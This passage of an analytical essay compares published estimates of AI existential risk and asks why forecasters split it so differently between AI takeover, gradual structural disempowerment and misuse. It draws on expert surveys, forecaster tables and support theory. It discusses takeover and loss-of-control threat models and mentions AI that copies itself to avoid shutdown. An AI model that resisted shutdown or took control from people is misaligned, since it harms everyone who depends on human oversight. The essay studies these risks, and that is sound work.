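More recent surveys have asked about causes, but none described here divides one total among paths as the 2020 questionnaire did. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to covering the same ground with human experts. It reports a *Delphi study* of 272 experts, who answered anonymously over several rounds and saw one another's reasons between rounds. From a list of 24 risks, each expert rated only those they knew about.

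For each risk, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. The average estimate was 16.6% for competition between AI developers or states, 18.0% for concentration of power, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in AI systems. The average for misalignment was about 17%, almost the same as for competition.

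These percentages can't be parts of a single total, because eighteen of the risks scored at least 10% and those alone would add up to 180% or more. The categories overlap heavily. If a company rushes out a deceptive system and it does enormous damage, the case could come under competition, dangerous capabilities or misalignment. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would occur. Their threshold is also far below existential catastrophe, since a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars is enough.

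The study is more informative about what experts think can be fixed. They expected practical, cost-effective precautions to lower the chance of catastrophe from competition by 10 points, to 7%, but the chance from the concentration of power by only 7 points, to 11%. This is some evidence against Critch's view that competition carries on when anyone interferes with it, but it is weak because the experts were looking only five years ahead and each could imagine different precautions.

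The Forecasting Research Institute posed a more precise question in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026. Experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate for such an event by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The published results don't divide these figures between takeover and multipolar failure, and they wouldn't count a loss of control that killed no one.

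The institute does report expected causes for a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often named critical infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Those answers can't be carried over to existential catastrophe, since a faulty program that shuts down a power grid can kill 50 people without permanently damaging humanity's future.

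*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) set out to measure how convincing AI experts find various threat models, which are accounts of how AI could cause disaster. This is useful for locating disagreements, but a person can find two threat models equally convincing and still think one is far more likely to happen first.

The only recent survey to ask about both total risk and its cause polled language models rather than people. In November 2026, for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave 241 models a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers and had each choose one primary cause from a list of four. Loss of control over AI accounted for 88% of the answers, competitive pressure for 10%, failures inside organisations for 1%, and malicious use for almost none. The competitive pressure option included automation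 that leads to dependence on AI and the gradual displacement of humanity, so it covers much of what Critch and Duvenaud fear.

Even with human respondents, 10% of answers naming a structural cause would not mean that respondents attributed 10% of the risk to such causes. If everyone on a panel thought loss of control accounted for 60% of the risk and competition for 40%, they would all choose loss of control, and competition would receive 0% of the answers. The 2020 survey avoided this problem by letting respondents divide their probability among several scenarios.

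The language models' answers are also not independent. The middle 90% of their risk estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8%, while the researchers' answers to the same question ranged from 0 to 70%. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, shaped by training. The 88% may therefore mainly reflect how much more people have written about rogue AI than about the alternatives.

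## Why the structural share differs so much

The table gives the main individual estimates in percentage points, with a blank where an author gave no figure. The "Other" column holds points an author left unassigned or attributed to a mixed group of causes.

| Author | Date | Outcome counted | Horizon | Takeover | Structural | Misuse | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | April 2023 | Irreversibly ruined future | 10 years after powerful AI | 22 | | | 24 | 46 |
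| Ngo | April 2023 | Doom, including takeovers that people survive | | 24 | | 7 | 33 | 31 |
| Critch | May 2023 | Extinction | 50 years | 15–25 | About 50 | | 5–15 | About 80 |
| Critch | October 2024 | Extinction | 2050 | 35 | 50 | | | 85 |
| Greenblatt | 2025 | Misaligned takeover | | About 40 | | | | |
| Reader of the gradual disempowerment paper | 2025 | Takeover, disempowerment or loss of democracy | | About 10 | | | About 40 | |
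| Duvenaud | August 2025 | Loss of almost everything he values | 2100 | | | | | 70–80 |
| Alexander | 2026 | Humanity eliminated or its potential curtailed | | 20 | | | 24 | 44 |
| Adelstein | 2026 | Everyone killed or disempowered | | 2.6 | | About 8 | | About 10.6 |
| Shlegeris | 2026 | AI takeover | 10 years | About 35 | | | | |
| Greenblatt | 2026 | AI takeover | 2040 | 35–40 | | | | |
| Christiano | September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | 3 years | 15 | | | | |

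Ngo's total leaves out his 33 unassigned points. The totals for Alexander and Adelstein add up figures that they published separately.

Only Critch has an entry in the structural column. For most of the others, readers have to decide how much of "Other" belongs there, and they can reasonably disagree. Part of the spread in structural shares therefore comes from how the estimates are classified, and would remain even if all the authors expected the same events. The rest comes from real disagreements about what AI will do to the world and which outcomes would be terrible.

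### Sorting the same points differently

Christiano's 2023 figures, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reprints, allow at least three structural shares:

| What counts as structural | Points out of 46 | Structural share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 15 points for ruining the future without takeover or mass death | 15 | 33% |
| Everything except takeover | 24 | 52% |
| Everything except takeover, plus takeover by AI that other AI built | 31 | 67% |

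The second row adds 9 points for deaths from causes such as war and terrorism, although terrorism is misuse. The third row adds 7 points for futures in which AI systems seize power. Counting these as structural means blaming the competition that led people to hand over the engineering, so this row is the most strained of the three. Even 33% may be too high, because the 15 points include permanent dystopias, which a dictator might create deliberately.

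Critch's 2024 structural share of 59% lies between the second and third rows, so Christiano's share is higher under the loosest sorting, at 67%. Even then, Critch gives structural failure a higher probability, 50 percentage points compared with Christiano's 31.

The split of Critch's own 85 points can vary just as much, as the next table shows by applying different rules to them. The fractions in the second and third rows are invented because he gives none.

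| Rule | Structural points | Structural share |
|---|---|---|
| Critch's own rule | 50 | 59% |
| War has its own category, and a third of the slow extinctions end in war | 33 | 39% |
| The immediate cause of death decides, and a machine economy does the killing in 10 of the 35 points for early loss of control | 60 | 71% |
| Any future that AI systems end up running is a takeover | 0 | 0% |

The last rule makes some sense because Critch describes his 50 points as humanity gradually ceding control of the Earth to AGI, and he expects only a minority to accept this willingly. If AI systems govern against most people's wishes, that fits a broad definition of takeover.

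His vocabulary adds to the difficulty. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, he described the slow catastrophe as people gradually losing control of how the global economy works, but in 2024 he used "loss of control" to distinguish the early catastrophe from the slow one. If a questionnaire offers "loss of control" as a cause, people who fear either path could choose it.

### Deaths and deadlines

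If Christiano had counted only mass death, his share outside takeover would be 9/20, or 45%, instead of 52%. The change is small because he estimates that takeovers and other catastrophes are about equally deadly. In his estimates, most people survive the first ten years in half of the takeovers (11 of 22 percentage points) and in somewhat more than half of the other catastrophes (15 of 24).

For someone else, the same change could raise the structural share sharply. Suppose a person gives 40 points to takeover and 20 to structural failure, a structural share of 33%. Like Greenblatt, this person thinks a takeover has a 25% chance of ending in extinction but, like Critch, expects structural failure to kill everyone. If only extinction counts, takeover falls to 10 points, structural failure stays at 20, and the structural share doubles to 67%.

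People differ widely in how much of their estimated probability of doom comes from extinction. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so extinction by 2050 makes up at least three-quarters of his total. A commenter who thought this ratio much too high gave 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050, or one-sixth of the total. The two would give nearly the same answer to a survey that asked only about extinction by 2050.

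Deadlines have an even larger effect on Critch's split. He places 28 of his 35 points for early loss of control before 2030 and 40 of his 50 structural points between 2030 and 2040. At most 10 structural points can therefore fall before 2030, so the structural share of catastrophes that become unavoidable by then is at most 10/38, or about 26%, compared with 59% overall. This limit is rough because Critch, in the comments under the essay *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, gives the 40 points as 44, although he calls them 80% of 50. With 44 points, the limit would be 6/34, or about 18%.

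Christiano's three-year estimate and Shlegeris's ten-year estimate cover the period in which a slow process has least time to finish.

Deadlines also complicate the comparison between Christiano and Critch. Christiano gives 9 points to deaths outside takeover and Critch gives 50, but Christiano counts only deaths within ten years of powerful AI. Critch expects AGI by the end of 2029 and the last deaths from industrial dehumanization between 2040 and 2050, so some of his 50 points may fall outside Christiano's ten years. Christiano's broader category of ruined futures would include most of those points, because it requires only that the damage be irreversible by then.

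### Which cause comes first

An author who adds up the categories has to put each future in only one, even if it fits two. Under Critch's rule, which gives priority to loss of control, Duvenaud's mixed futures count as takeover. An author who classified futures by their earliest cause would count them as gradual disempowerment.

Ngo's figures show how this works when the total stays fixed. The reconstruction of his arithmetic takes out misuse first and takeover second. Reversing the order gives:

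| | Misuse first | Takeover first |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Takeover | 24.1 | 26.8 |
| **Total** | **30.8** | **30.8** |
| **Misuse share** | **22%** | **13%** |

Ngo's beliefs are the same in both columns. The 2.7 points that move are the probability of futures in which both takeover and multipolar failure would have happened, all counted under whichever category comes first.

### What "other" may contain

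Some estimates leave part of the risk unassigned, and that part may include structural failure. Ngo's structural share could be anywhere from zero to 52%, depending on how much of his unassigned 33 points is structural, and Alexander's anywhere from zero to 55%, because he doesn't divide his 24 points by cause.

One response is to stop asking for a single number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance and only a little from randomness. Its example is a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. The mathematical methods that CSET recommends keep both numbers, with 1/6 as the *belief* that a star will come up and 4/6 as the *plausibility*.

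On Ngo's figures, takeover would have a belief of 24% and a plausibility of 57%, because all 33 unassigned points might be takeovers. Structural failure would have a belief of zero and a plausibility of 33%. The two ranges overlap between 24 and 33%, so we can't tell from the figures alone which danger is larger. Reporting both ends of each range is more honest than calling the structural share zero, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose between two programmes.

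### How a list raises the total

People judge an event to be more likely when they see its parts spelled out. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in *Support Theory* (1994), which holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities.

In one of their experiments, people estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. When the question listed natural causes separately, the average estimates were 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes. Listing them separately raised the total by about a quarter, to 73%.

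People might have taken the longer list as a hint that the researchers thought those causes were important. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. A phone number gives no hint about family size, yet the estimates added up to more than 100%.

Practical experience doesn't remove the effect. In a later experiment, 32 men who knew how to plan searches estimated the probability that a fictional missing person had left the search area. Those who first went through five ways the person could have left gave a higher probability than those who first went through the possibilities inside the area.

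Critch wrote several detailed stories of multipolar failure before he gave it 50 points. Ngo listed takeover and misuse but nothing structural. Support theory predicts a difference in that direction even between people with the same evidence, but the effect may not be large enough to explain the gap. If listing specific structural failures raised Christiano's 15 points by the same proportion as listing diseases raised estimates of natural deaths, he would give 19 points, and the structural share would rise from 33% to 38%. That increase is far smaller than the difference between Ngo and Critch, although nobody has measured the effect on forecasts of AI catastrophe.

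The theory also predicts that listing the alternatives to an event lowers its judged probability. Adelstein's chain is a list of five ways to avoid catastrophe, so his 2.6% may be too low for the same reason that a long list of disasters gives a total that is too high. Tversky and Koehler found the effect weaker when people estimated frequencies, so asking how many of a hundred futures end in each way might reduce it.

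When a forecaster fixes the total probability of catastrophe first, a longer list of structural dangers can't raise that total, but it can still distort the split by leading the forecaster to assign less of it to loss of control. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes* (2023) uses a model of this kind. It starts with a 26% chance of an AGI-related catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, then multiplies this by the fraction of such catastrophes that involve loss of control and by the chance that one of those is unrecoverable.

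### Two beliefs behind one share

A structural share combines a belief about takeover with a belief about what happens if takeover doesn't occur. The table below separates the two. Its third column covers every path except takeover, because most authors don't give a purely structural figure.

| Author | Chance of takeover | Chance of another catastrophe if there is no takeover | Share of the total outside takeover |
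|---|---|---|---|
| Critch, 2024 | 35% | 77% | 59% |
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Alexander | 20% | 30% | 55% |
| Ngo | 24% | 9–52% | 22–62% |
| Adelstein | 2.6% | About 8% | About 75% |

Adelstein puts the largest share of his total catastrophe risk outside takeover because he gives takeover such a low probability. He gives another catastrophe only about an 8% chance if there is no takeover. Christiano and Alexander nearly agree with each other about the risk in a world that avoids takeover.

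If *t* is the chance of takeover and *s* the chance of structural failure when there is no takeover, and no other path exists, then:

structural share = (1 − t)s / (t + (1 − t)s)

Different combinations of the two give very different results:

| Chance of takeover | Structural risk of 5% if no takeover | Structural risk of 30% if no takeover | Structural risk of 77% if no takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
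| 5% | 49% | 85% | 94% |
| 20% | 17% | 55% | 75% |
| 40% | 7% | 31% | 54% |
| 80% | 1% | 7% | 16% |

The top left cell comes from an optimist who puts the total risk below 10%. The 54% further down comes from someone who puts the probability of disaster at 86%. Their structural shares are nearly the same, although they disagree widely about the total risk.

### Can people with obedient AI coordinate?

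That table mostly reflects one disagreement. Greenblatt expects people with loyal AI advisers to see a loss of power coming and prevent it, while Critch expects competition to continue anyway, helped by people who don't mind the result. Christiano largely shared Greenblatt's view, arguing that companies that truly served their owners would protect them.

This disagreement is easier to see in *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Critch's 77% is odds of about 3.3 to 1 in favour, and Christiano's 31% is about 2.3 to 1 against. To move from Christiano's estimate to Critch's, a person would need evidence about 7.5 times as likely to appear if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Greenblatt gave no figure, but if his is about 5%, he would need evidence about 64 times as likely to reach Critch's estimate. If Critch's 77% were 5% instead, his structural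 share would fall from 59% to about 8%, with his early loss-of-control risk unchanged.

A participant in another online discussion held a version of Critch's view but was less pessimistic. They put the total risk at about 20 to 30% and attributed most of it to multipolar failure, through the difficulty of managing complex systems of many AIs and an economy that separates from humans. They expected developers to align individual systems well enough to prevent a takeover by a single one.

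### How robust are institutions?

Ngo thinks it takes active effort to derail the world. Christiano agrees about extinction but doubts that permanent dystopias and unwise commitments require such effort. Duvenaud doubts that institutions will keep serving people they no longer need. If Christiano lowered his estimate for catastrophe without takeover from 24% to Ngo's 7%, his total would drop from 46% to 29%, and the share outside takeover would drop from 52% to 24%.

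Alexander is optimistic about the risk of coups but still assigns 24 percentage points to catastrophes other than hostile AI, so optimism about institutions doesn't always go with a low estimate for those catastrophes.

This belief and the previous one are related, but a person can hold either without the other. A country with excellent courts could still fail to persuade its rivals to slow down, and several governments could reach a firm agreement that lets each of them ignore its own citizens.

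### How hard is alignment?

A higher risk of early takeover leaves fewer futures in which a slow failure can occur. With Critch's 77% held fixed, a takeover risk of 20% would raise his structural share from 59% to 75%, and a risk of 80% would lower it to 16%. Two people who agree entirely about competition and institutions can therefore report very different structural shares if only one of them expects developers to keep control of the first powerful systems.

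Adelstein and Alexander are hopeful that AI can help solve alignment, much more so than Greenblatt and Shlegeris. Better news about alignment would lower everyone's total risk estimate, but it would also raise the structural share for anyone who assigns some structural risk, so a rising share is not a sign that the world has become more dangerous.

### Is it a catastrophe if people live?

Some authors disagree mainly about values. If Duvenaud thought a busy future without humans was good, his estimate would fall from 70 to 80% to 5 or 10%, even though he would expect the same things to happen.

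Greenblatt also disagrees on this question with the reader who expects most futures to end in permanent disempowerment. If those futures count as catastrophes, along with extinction, the reader's total is about 92%, of which roughly 68 to 84% doesn't involve extinction.

A third participant in that exchange would not regard it as a tragic loss if 90% of the galaxy served alien purposes and 10% served human flourishing, even if ten times as many happy people could otherwise have existed. The pessimistic reader replied that AIs wouldn't give humanity even 1%. They disagree about how much humans will get as well as how much would be enough. The third participant would be content with 10% and the reader might not be, though both might call a millionth a catastrophe. A p(doom) combines these two disagreements, but asking each of them what share they expect humans to get would separate them.

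### Does discussion narrow the gap?

The best evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), a study that brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk and 11 people concerned about it. They spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The other two sceptics and all the concerned participants were experts on AI or its risks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

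| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap in odds shrank from a factor of about 330 to about 210, which is still very large. Many participants said they changed their numbers for reasons other than the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

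Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The concerned group's strongest cruxes tended to be about alignment, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technology and real demonstrations of AI seeking power, so evidence that persuades one group may not persuade the other.

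Near-term economic effects were not strong cruxes for either group. Critch and Duvenaud would watch automation and its consequences, so both groups may have paid little attention to structural failure, even though they disagreed about the total risk. However, the study did not ask them to split their estimates, and a slow process might show few signs by 2030 even if it were under way.

The two groups almost agreed when asked a different question. The concerned group gave a median chance of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, so their odds differed by a factor of only about 1.6. Both groups also thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main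 force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The Forecasting Research Institute changed the outcome and the time horizon together, so their effects can't be separated. The result is still strong evidence that people who disagree widely about "existential catastrophe by 2100" can have much more similar expectations about whether AI eventually goes badly. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which is a stronger reason to doubt a sudden takeover than a decline over centuries. A sceptic could therefore give a tiny total probability for this century and a high structural share for the millennium.

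Some of the disagreement was about how to reason. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for prediction. One reader of the results suggested that anyone who expects a break with the past has to supply a theory, so the concerned group may not favour long arguments in general. Another reader agreed, but thought that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records should count heavily against it. Both points apply to Critch's and Duvenaud's accounts as much as to the case for takeover.

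Whether their peers would change their minds was also a highly informative crux for both groups. That makes sense if a peer may have noticed something new, but it means that a group's estimate can stay the same partly because its members are waiting for one another to change their minds.

People can also react to the same news in opposite ways. After prominent scientists and an open letter drew attention to AI risk in 2023, one researcher lowered their p(doom) from 85% to 70% because good regulation looked more likely. Another person also thought things were going better than they had expected, but became more pessimistic. Most of their hope had rested on AI progress stalling or on humanity handling the risk exceptionally well, which included taking the less obvious dangers outside takeover seriously, and neither had happened.

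A newer study suggests that people who are new to the subject change their minds more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Respondents estimated how likely AI would be to cause extinction or severe disempowerment if its development continued unimpeded. After the event, 60% of those who knew little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

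The median afterwards was 70%, but this isn't comparable with the estimates in the opening table, because most of those allow for efforts to prevent disaster. The audience chose to attend, and Soares co-wrote the book. Kestin and Soares asked for a single total, so the newcomers' answers don't show whether they became more afraid of takeover, gradual disempowerment or both.
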